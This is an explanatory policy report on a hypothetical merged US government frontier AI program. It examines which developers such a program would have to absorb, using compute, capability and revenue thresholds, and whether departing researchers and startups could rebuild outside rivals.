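# Frontier AI competitors left outside a merged US government program

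## What would a merged US frontier AI program be?

A merged US frontier AI program would be a single project, owned or directed by the federal government, that takes over the most advanced model training of the leading American AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI now do that training separately and in competition. Each is a frontier developer, an organization that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. Some supporters want a merger mainly to keep the United States ahead of China. Others want to end a commercial race in which every company has a reason to skimp on safety to avoid falling behind. No such merger has happened, and the proposals include little about who would remain outside it. An outsider would be a new startup, a foreign company or another government that could develop frontier AI without belonging to the program.

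### Where the idea comes from

The usual model for a merged program is the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the first atomic bombs during World War II. Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made the comparison in 2023, remarking that America had one Manhattan Project, not three. He presumably meant that a country that considers a technology decisive for its security does not leave several private teams to compete over it.

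In "The Project", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that matches people across all kinds of intellectual work. He expected the AI and cloud companies to join this national effort more or less willingly, in an arrangement closer to the Pentagon's relationship with its large contractors than to a government seizure of the labs.

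Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The Commission wanted a national program in order to race. A merger meant to stop American companies from racing one another would have a different goal, though the same institution might serve both. A national program also doesn't have to be a merger, since the government could pay the existing companies to do the work and leave them separate.

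Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, one of the companies a merger would absorb, has also expressed sympathy for the idea. In March 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of AI, he said he had long thought it might be better if building AGI were a government project. Futurism reported that he added that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. By the autumn the proposal had blunter advocates, including Ackerman (2026), who likened AI to a weapon of mass destruction in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* and objected to leaving it in the hands of oligarchs. Adam Thierer opposes the idea in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management or public ownership in the name of safety,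 security or jobs.

Researchers have treated the merger mostly as a scenario to prepare for. Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make it less dangerous if it happens, without taking a position on whether it is likely or desirable. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call their version the US National Project and advise against it. They rate its risks of war and of losing control of the AI as high but its risk of misuse as low, and they count limited proliferation among its advantages. The low misuse rating depends on there being few capable developers outside the project, but they leave how the project could bring in other developers, domestic and foreign, as an open research question.

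### What the program would take over

Understanding what such a program would merge requires a rough idea of how companies make a frontier model. The model is a very large neural network whose weights, a long list of numbers, determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these weights. In pre-training, the first and traditionally most expensive phase, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across trillions of fragments, and after each batch the training software shifts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is awkward to use. In post-training, the developer adjusts the same weights further using smaller sets of chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the software rewards successful attempts at tasks such as programming or mathematics. Developers have put a growing share of their effort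 into this phase. The finished weights are a computer file, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model or train it further.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Here it measures an amount of work done, not a speed. For pre-training, a common rule of thumb is

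C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights and D is the number of text fragments (tokens) that the network processes. The factor of six arises because each weight takes part in about two operations when the network makes a prediction and about four more when the software works out the correction. A model with 500 billion weights that trains on 30 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. That falls just short of 10^26 FLOP, the compute threshold above which President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to notify the government of their training plans, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If one AI chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 30,000 such chips for a little over three months.

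Few organizations can assemble that much hardware, so pre-training is a natural place to draw the boundary of a merged program. The fullest comparison of one project with several is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. One design it considers is a centralized project that would do only pre-training and safety testing. No other project would do pre-training, but private companies would get access to models close to the best, fine-tune them (a form of post-training) and sell the results.

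The minimal definition is practical because it specifies what to count. It does not require OpenAI or Google to disappear as companies, or their shareholders to lose everything. But it has two weaknesses concerning outsiders. First, someone who obtains a strong model's weights can skip pre-training and put all available compute into improving the model, and a count of pre-training projects would miss that developer. Second, a program that shares its models widely keeps in business the firms and engineers best able to leave and start pre-training again. Forethought tentatively thinks centralization would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It favors sharing because companies competing to sell access would spread some of that power, making a single project safer for everyone else.

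### Soft nationalization

A government can control AI companies without merging them or taking them out of private hands, by gradually adding contracts, minority shareholdings, orders and rules. This is called soft nationalization. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* judges that this process is already under way in the United States and that formal nationalization is not close. The article expects the government to escalate in stages, first gaining visibility through reporting duties and model evaluations, then a say over certain training runs and releases, and then an operational role, with classified development and priority claims on hardware. The government would seriously consider an outright takeover only if those measures disappointed it or a crisis occurred.

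The reasons for expecting the softer course are mostly practical. A takeover would raise disputes over compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust and the Constitution that would take a long time to settle. Model training is also tied to the companies' cloud contracts, energy deals and consumer products, so an agency could not easily take over that part alone. These are good reasons while officials regard AI as one important industry among others. They would matter less if officials came to believe that a private company was about to build something that could overturn the military balance, since governments have overridden larger commercial interests in wartime. The Cairo Review allows for this, and treats a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, which refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures", as an early sign of contingency planning.

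Who owns frontier AI projects is a separate question from how many there are, so soft nationalization and a merged program are not two points on one scale. The federal government owns both Los Alamos and Livermore, and it founded Livermore in 1952 partly so that the two weapons laboratories would compete. Conversely, Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilization, to claim so much computing capacity that nobody else could do frontier training, without taking ownership of any AI company. The number of independent projects is what matters for ending a race, and soft nationalization in its ordinary form leaves several of them running.

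### The position in early December 2026

Everything the federal government has done so far is on the soft side. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). The Cairo Review notes that the order rejects licensing, but it also describes a temporary restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 model at the government's direction, which suggests that officials will improvise when they have no settled procedure. Public shareholdings are also under discussion. Trump spoke in June of a "partnership in this revolution", and Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, took him to be open to partial government ownership. The administration had already bought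 a stake in the chipmaker Intel. Minority stakes in five companies would give them a common shareholder but would not merge them.

On 29 September the leading companies signed the White House Accord. According to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*, it consists of voluntary internal controls, external audits and regular talks on safety standards. Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after his preferred term for AI, and put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge. Its job, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), is to coordinate federal efforts and consult companies and the public. It has 120 days to report to the president, which puts the report in early 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*,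 its charter asks it to consider whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, which suggests that the administration is still some distance from running the laboratories itself.

Two other federal efforts have names that could be mistaken for a merger, but neither takes over any company's training. According to TRT World, the Genesis Mission is a Department of Energy effort to connect national-laboratory supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one research platform. The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force dates from 5 November and pursues foreign agents, criminals and fraudsters who might compromise American AI (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026).

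The midterm elections in November gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress from January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new majorities to press for safety rules on frontier models, but the law firm considers the scope and timing of any statute uncertain with a Republican president. The proposed measures presuppose separate companies. One bill, described in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require disclosure and audits where AI systems help to build their successors. On 30 November the companies' leaders asked for binding limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the government have authority to block training runs or releases, and Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman argued for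 shared limits on how capable AI systems may become. The companies had not merged, even in part, and the Axios report that appeared as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) observed that no new laws had followed in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first appeal in September.

### The argument for merging, and what "complete" would mean

A merger would end racing only if no close rival remained. Each developer hurries, and takes less care than it otherwise would, because a rival might overtake it if it paused. Supporters expect that once these developers work under one direction, the program can stop to test a worrying model, or decline to build it, without losing its place. But if a startup or another government is close behind when the program wants to pause, the program faces the same choice the separate companies did. This is true whether the rival is American or foreign, and whether or not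 it existed at the time of the merger.

The argument could fail for other reasons. Forethought observes that teams inside one project may race each other, that regulation might have reduced racing between separate companies anyway, and that competition sometimes makes developers more careful, as when they scrutinize one another's systems. China might also respond to an American merger by speeding up. Even if none of these problems arose, the argument would still depend on the condition about close rivals.

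Whether it holds depends on how complete the merger is, and people can mean very different things by "one project". The most modest standard is that the program include every US frontier developer on the day of the merger. This would require a short list of well-known companies and some means of bringing each of them in. Aschenbrenner's picture of laboratories joining a national effort roughly matches this standard.

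A program that met this standard might have American rivals again within a few years. Researchers can resign, investors can fund new companies, and training a model of given capability gets cheaper as methods improve. The merger itself may make starting a rival more attractive. Forethought reasons that if the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, a second project can split the market with the first and still cover its costs, and a single government program that sold little to the public would leave much of the demand unmet. The government would need a standing power over people and companies that did not exist when it drew up the list in order to include or prevent every later US developer.

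The most demanding standard covers every developer in the world. American law alone cannot achieve that, so the program would need other governments to cooperate or some way to stop developers in countries that refuse. Barnett and Scher's National Project is meant to meet this standard, since its purpose includes unilateral American control over AI development everywhere.

The Manhattan Project shows how much the standards differ. No American company was building its own atomic bomb during the war. Congress then kept private competitors out with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which reserved fissile material and the plants that produced it for the government. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in August 1949. Warner's comparison is therefore sound for the United States but doesn't cover other countries. Even in the United States, the wartime government had an easier task, because it didn't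 have to absorb an existing bomb industry with customers and investors. Forethought's single western project would fall between the national standards and the worldwide one, because it would include an allied company such as France's Mistral but exclude every developer in China.

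## Which developers would the merger have to take in?

Even a merger that only had to include every US frontier developer on the day it happened would need a rule to identify them. The government could use training compute, model capabilities, or company size, or it could name the firms. No statute has set such a rule for a merger, but three US states and the European Union have defined the most advanced models and developers in order to impose safety duties on them. Anyone drafting a merger law would probably start from those definitions.

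The definitions would matter much more in a merger. California's law requires the companies it covers to publish some documents and report accidents. A merger would take away their control of frontier training, so companies near the threshold would have far more reason to arrange their affairs to stay outside it.

### Training compute

Regulators like compute because they can measure it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that the training compute of a given type of model correlates strongly with its capabilities, and that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers, who cannot afford to reach it. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, though the developer can contest this. The American states set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP.

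California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, set the pattern for defining frontier developers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the law's text, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A frontier developer is "large", and has heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

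An amendment gave New York's RAISE Act the same numbers. The original New York State Senate text covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from these, meaning trained on their outputs, if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment replaced a compute-based test of company size with California's revenue test and delayed enforcement until January 2027. The amendment also removed the distillation clause.

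Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*. The law takes effect in January 2027, and its main duties for large developers, including audits, start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws together as a de facto national standard.

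Some details of the legal drafting would matter more in a merger than they do now. Without the distillation clause, a company that copies a stronger model's abilities is not a frontier developer unless its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. It is unclear whether a startup that fine-tunes somebody else's open-weight model counts. California and New York both add the computing power used in the original training run to that used in later modifications, which could make the startup a frontier developer immediately. But both also refer to the computing power that the person "has used", which suggests that only the startup's own share counts. The New York State Senate's amended text limits "person" to nongovernmental bodies, so a federally owned program would not be a frontier developer in New York, though a private startup doing the same work would be.

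The larger weakness is that training compute has become a poorer guide to capability. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's September 2024 model o1, which improved on its predecessors through reinforcement learning that taught it to reason at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Such models also do better with more time to think, so part of their capability comes from compute the developer uses after training.

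Ball and Ramakrishnan list further problems with counting compute. Somebody has to decide whether the total includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, whether a failed run that restarts from a saved copy counts twice, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. A company that wanted to stay out of a merger would choose the answers that kept it below the threshold. Any fixed threshold also becomes less effective as training methods improve.

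### How many models and developers cross the lines

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI models, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The newest models are from mid-2025, so the count for late 2026 must be higher. The 33 models came from twelve developers, seven of them American: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection. ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu are Chinese, Mistral is French and Aramco is Saudi. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the models.

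Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch puts xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and, speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Several others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no estimate because their developers disclosed too little.

These estimates are too rough to decide a company's legal status. Where developers don't give details, Epoch often infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold of 10^25. Epoch also lists 22 other models that it believes fall below that threshold, though it cannot rule out that they exceed it. A government with the power to demand records could make much better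 estimates, but only for companies it already knew about.

The numbers are likely to grow quickly. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 figure may prove too high, since Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counted only a handful when it described the new Illinois law. But developers disclose so little that it is hard to tell whether the increase is slow or unreported.

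Kumar and Manning use a different method in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). They estimate the total compute that will be available for training and running AI models, then divide the training portion among models of different sizes, following the trends from 2017 to 2023. For the end of 2028, they forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with 90% confidence in each range. If Epoch's count grew at a steady rate between its two dates, it would be about 106 at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range for 10^26.

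A merger takes in developers, and there are fewer developers than models. Epoch's list has 2.75 models per developer. At that ratio, 45 to 148 models would mean roughly 16 to 54 developers worldwide. The conversion is crude, but it suggests that a 10^26 FLOP threshold that covered only a few American companies on the day of the merger would cover many more developers two or three years later, most of them well behind the frontier.

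The government could instead tie the threshold to the largest model of the day. Kumar and Manning find that the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest stays at about 15 from year to year, and the number within a factor of about three stays at about 7, though the uncertainty around both figures is wide. A moving threshold suits a merger meant to end a race, because a rival is more dangerous the closer it is to the leader. It is much less useful if the merger is meant to keep a particular capability out of private hands, because the threshold would rise past models that had worried the government a year earlier. And if the largest model belongs to a secret government program, nobody outside the program can work out what the threshold is.

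### Measured capability

Officials care about compute mainly as a sign of capability, so they might prefer to test for capability directly. The EU's AI Act does this in part. It defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models and lets the European Commission change the compute threshold as hardware and algorithms improve, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. California requires only a yearly review, which ends in recommendations to the legislature. The think tank wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on the capabilities that create the risks.

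A test of this kind would catch a small model that matched a large one, but often late. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that dangerous properties are most likely to arise during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous. A capability trigger also gives a company a reason not to look for dangerous properties, and that reason would be much stronger if the company could lose its frontier business over a bad test result.

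Under SB 53, California's reviewers should aim for a definition that lets developers tell before training whether the law covers them, and lets other parties verify the answer. A definition based on capability is poorly suited to the first aim, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet.

### Company size

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. Their sample wording covers any person or organization that spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They expect the group of companies at the frontier to change more slowly than the models do, and think legislators could follow it more easily. They estimate that the United States has five to ten such firms.

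An entity rule also covers risks that don't belong to any single model, such as poor protection of secret training methods or many small models working together. This part of their argument applies well to a merger, which would need the people and methods as much as the finished weights. A company might try to avoid the rule by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but they argue that banking and labor law already have tests for companies under common control, and that a firm at the frontier would find it hard to hide. SB 53's affiliate clause similarly adds together the revenues of all the companies in a group.

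Company tests handle small, capable newcomers badly. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that entity-based regulation may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, and they say they have no very good answer for that case. California's legislature likewise acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be necessary. Sparing startups is one attraction of the approach in ordinary regulation, but it would be a serious gap in a merger because an excluded startup might keep the race going.

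If each of the 30,000 chips in the earlier example of a 10^26 FLOP run rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $140 million. A startup could therefore pay for a training run above the state threshold and still spend far less than $1 billion a year. A revenue test would be worse at catching such startups, because a company with nothing to sell has no revenue. The state laws partly avoid this problem by applying the revenue test only to the heavier duties, so a startup whose training run exceeds 10^26 operations is still a frontier developer.

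Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention combined triggers. A merger would need one in which either high training compute or high spending was enough to include a developer, because each test would cover some developers that the other missed. The resulting list would be longer and would include some companies that posed no threat to the program's lead.

### Naming the firms, and ten cases

Naming firms is the simplest method. Every company knows whether it is included, and nobody has to estimate FLOP. But a list depends on what its author was looking for. When Epoch searched for large models, it concentrated on Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance, which it knew had enough hardware for large-scale training. That group left out Anthropic, which turned out to have made five of the 33 models.

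The table applies one version of each test to ten developers in late 2026. The compute figures are the highest on Epoch's mid-2025 list, and newer models may well have used more. The capability entries are rough judgments.

| Developer | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP? | Model among the most capable? | Over $500 million in revenue, with affiliates? | Among the five usually named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
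| OpenAI | Unknown (6.4 × 10^25, GPT-4.5) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Probably (1.5 × 10^26, Claude Opus 4) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Unknown (5.0 × 10^25, Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Unknown (5.2 × 10^25, Llama 4 Behemoth) | Depends on the margin | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes (4.6 × 10^26, Grok-3) | Depends on the margin | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Unknown (no model listed) | Probably not | Yes | No |
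| Amazon | Unknown (no model listed) | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Unknown (1.8 × 10^25, Nemotron-4 340B) | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown (no model listed) | Unknown | Probably not | No |
| Mistral | Unknown (2.1 × 10^25, Mistral Large 2) | No | Unknown | No |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be in the merger on any sensible reading. Meta and xAI would have to be included if the program listed companies by name, but under a capability test their inclusion would depend on how close to the best model their models had to be. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia would be in under some tests and out under others. A revenue test alone would include all three, but it would also include supermarkets and oil companies, so the states apply it only to firms that have already crossed the compute threshold. Whether these three have crossed it is not public. The program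 would have to deal with them in any case, because developers outside the merger would go to them for chips and cloud computing.

Safe Superintelligence is the hardest case. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in 2024 with two colleagues, and they announced that it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. While it kept to that plan, a revenue test could miss it, and a capability test would miss it until someone outside the company saw a model. The government could identify it in time only by its compute or planned spending, and would have to inspect its records to know either. Mistral is an easier case because it is a French company, so a purely national merger would exclude it whether or not it is above the American threshold. On Epoch's figures, it is above the European one.

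The government would probably name the firms it wanted at the start and add a standing rule, based on compute or spending, for developers that appeared later.

### Taking a team out of Alphabet or Meta

The government would also have to decide how much of each company to include. OpenAI and Anthropic exist mainly to build frontier models, so a merger could absorb them more or less whole. Google DeepMind is one division of Alphabet, and Meta's frontier group is a small part of a social media and advertising business. To take in either team without also taking over businesses such as YouTube or Instagram, the government would have to separate it from its parent company.

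The affiliate clauses in the state definitions count subsidiaries with their parents so that a group cannot hide its size. They are little help with a merger, which would have to divide a group and decide what the remaining company could do. The program would take the researchers, the model weights, the training code and the unpublished methods. The parent would also have to delete its own copies of the weights and code. Methods are harder to remove, because engineers who stayed would remember them. Part of Google DeepMind works in London, where an American order might not apply.

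The chips would be difficult to divide between the merged program and the companies' other businesses. Google designs its own AI processors and uses its data centers for search and cloud customers as well as for training. Meta runs its recommendation and advertising systems on hardware similar to what it uses for its language models. In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would have about 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of that year. If the government took nine-tenths of a stock that size, Meta would have 35,000 chips left for its other work. If it could spare those chips for training, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under three months.

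Most of the data would stay with the companies too. The program could copy the datasets that the team had already prepared, but Google's search index, YouTube's videos and the posts of Meta's users belong to businesses that would go on collecting them. Many useful staff would also stay, including the engineers who keep tens of thousands of chips working together and the product teams who adapt models for customers.

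Many of Google's products already use Gemini. If the program let Alphabet keep a copy of the weights, the company could continue post-training a model close to the frontier. If the program kept the weights and sold access, those products would depend on a government supplier, and Alphabet would have a strong commercial reason to train a replacement. It would still have the money, chips, data and experienced engineers to try, making it a stronger outside competitor than almost any startup.

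A spending test might stop covering Alphabet for a time after its AI team was separated. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording, Alphabet's past spending would keep it covered through the calendar year after the separation. It would then not be covered until it again spent, or planned to spend, more than $1 billion a year on developing broadly capable AI. To prevent a restart, the government would have to take the team and also either forbid Alphabet to train above some threshold or take enough of its chips to make such training impossible.

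Absorbing the independent laboratories, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would not by itself give the program the hardware they use, because they have relied on cloud computing from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. It might not give the program exclusive use of their models either. Under the agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's models through 2032. If Microsoft were left outside the program, it would still have a legal claim to use some of the program's models unless the merger canceled those rights.

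## Could departing researchers start new frontier companies?

The government could take over a laboratory's weights and data centers, but employees could resign, and outside conscription the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on forced labor would keep the government from ordering them back. A merger would force thousands of researchers and engineers to decide at once whether to join. If the five laboratories had 5,000 people working on frontier models and one in twenty declined, 250 experienced people would be looking for work. Thinking Machines Lab, the startup of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has trained a large model from scratch and employs only about 200 people, according to The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’*.

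A reorganization inside one company may already have led researchers to leave and start a new one. Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) reports that on 5 August 2026 Alphabet reshuffled its AI division and several leaders of its Gemini models left. The same day, Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, and three longtime colleagues announced Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate the cycle of running experiments and learning from them. Four months later it had 43 people and had raised $1.2 billion. It is unclear whether the reshuffle prompted the departures or the other way round.

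### Who might refuse to join

Pay is probably the easiest obstacle to remove. The regular federal pay scale ends just below $200,000 a year, far less than leading AI researchers earn. The government could avoid that limit by employing researchers through a contractor, as it does at Los Alamos. It also caps the contractor salaries it will reimburse, but agencies may make exceptions for scientists and engineers. Shares in a fast-growing company would be harder to replace.

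Some people would object to the work itself. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, but only about a dozen resigned over it. Google then let the contract expire. Employees of a merged program would have less hope of changing its policy with a letter, and they could no longer move to a rival American laboratory, so more of them might leave the program. Classified work would also keep researchers from publishing the papers that build their reputations.

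Other critics of the industry might prefer a merger. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about advanced AI, argued that competition between developers could make safety harder to prioritize. Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that Coxon called for more coordination. A program meant to end the race would probably keep more people like him than one meant to beat China.

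Nationality could exclude more people than any of these objections. A 1995 executive order limits security clearances to US citizens, although agencies may give noncitizens with rare skills limited access to particular material. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* has the newest figures on where researchers come from, based on a sample of 10,280 authors at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 34% worked in the United States and 13% had taken their first degree there, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). Even if all of the 13% worked in the United States, they would make up only 38% of the US-based researchers, so at least three-fifths of that group must have taken their first degree abroad.

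Where researchers earned their first degree only roughly indicates where they were born, and it is a less reliable indicator of citizenship because many immigrants have since naturalized. The sample also includes university researchers, whom a merger would not affect. But the top researchers at company laboratories are at least as international. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that all 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were immigrants, and seven came from China. It also describes a researcher who left Anthropic partly because of the company's statements about China.

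Chinese researchers would be the hardest group for the program to clear, and losing them would do the most damage. A Paulson Institute study, cited in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, found that 38% of the top AI researchers at US organizations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who were at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the strongest open-weight models. Exclusion from every leading American laboratory would be a stronger reason to leave than anything those 100 people faced. Many noncitizens would also have to decide quickly, since a worker on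 an H-1B visa usually has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, which can be a startup.

The program could make exceptions, as the Manhattan Project did. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when his team started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942. But security officers would also remember Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British delegation at Los Alamos who passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

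### What earlier departures produced

People who leave frontier laboratories already have little trouble raising money. Singh cites *The Economist*'s count of 29 new research laboratories in two years, which together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had a commercial product. The table lists the best-known spinouts and two important companies founded in 2026.

| Company | Founded or launched | Money raised | Chips | Best public model |
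|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2020 or 2021 | $124 million at first, tens of billions since | Google, Amazon and Nvidia | Claude models, at the frontier |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | About $8 billion | Google, then Nvidia | None known |
| Reflection AI | 2024 | Over $2 billion | Rented from SpaceX and Nebius | Beam, October 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | About $2 billion | Nvidia | Inkling, July 2026 |
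| Ineffable Intelligence | Late 2025 | $1.1 billion | Nvidia, through Google Cloud | None known |
| AMI Labs | Winter 2025–26 | Over $1 billion | Not public | None known |
| Mirendil | June 2026 | $1.2 billion | Not public | None known |
| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | $1.2 billion | Not public | None known |

Among companies started by departing researchers, only Anthropic has reached the frontier, and it took about three years. Dario Amodei and other OpenAI employees founded it in 2020, according to Observer's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s A.I. Startup Hits $12B Valuation* (2025), though many accounts give 2021. It released its first Claude model in March 2023, and a year later Claude 3 Opus matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on many tests. Frontier training was much cheaper when Anthropic started, so its first $124 million in funding is a poor guide to what a founder would need now.

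Thinking Machines is more typical of recent entrants. It raised about $2 billion within five months of its launch, and nearly two-thirds of its team came from OpenAI, according to BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia and Jane Street back Mira Murati’s AI start-up* (2025). It released Inkling seventeen months after the launch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes a model with 975 billion weights, 41 billion of them active at a time, trained on 45 trillion tokens. Putting the active weights into the formula for pre-training compute gives about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the European threshold and about a ninth of the American one. The company said Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed.

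Two former DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI, which announced its Beam model more than a year and a half later. The company says Beam is competitive with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, according to CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models*. The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America’s Most Powerful Open-Weight AI* places Beam slightly behind the best models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. Two well-financed American teams have built respectable models without catching the leaders.

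Most of the others are too new to judge, and two are trying a different technical approach. David Silver, who worked on DeepMind's Go-playing systems, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London to build systems that learn from their own experience instead of human text (City AM, *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*). Yann LeCun left Meta to start AMI Labs because he believes language models are a dead end. If either man is right, a comparison of training runs will understate what his company can do. The companies that lose researchers often finance startups like these. *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026) lists Google among the investors in Mirendil, whose founders left Anthropic to apply AI to scientific research. Alphabet has also invested in Discovery Loop.

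Researchers also leave new companies for established ones. Thinking Machines lost two founders to OpenAI in January 2026, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?*, and has lost five founding members to Meta, according to Observer's *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup's A.I. Model in First Interview Since OpenAI* (2026). A merged program would have some of the same appeal because it would have the most compute, but it could not hire people to whom it refused clearance.

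### xAI as a test of speed

xAI is the best available case of how fast an entrant can reach the frontier when money is plentiful. Elon Musk registered the company in March 2023 and announced it in July, with about a dozen researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and elsewhere. Its first model, Grok-1, appeared that November and was well behind the leaders. xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion in December. In between, it opened a data center in Memphis with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which it claims to have built in 122 days.

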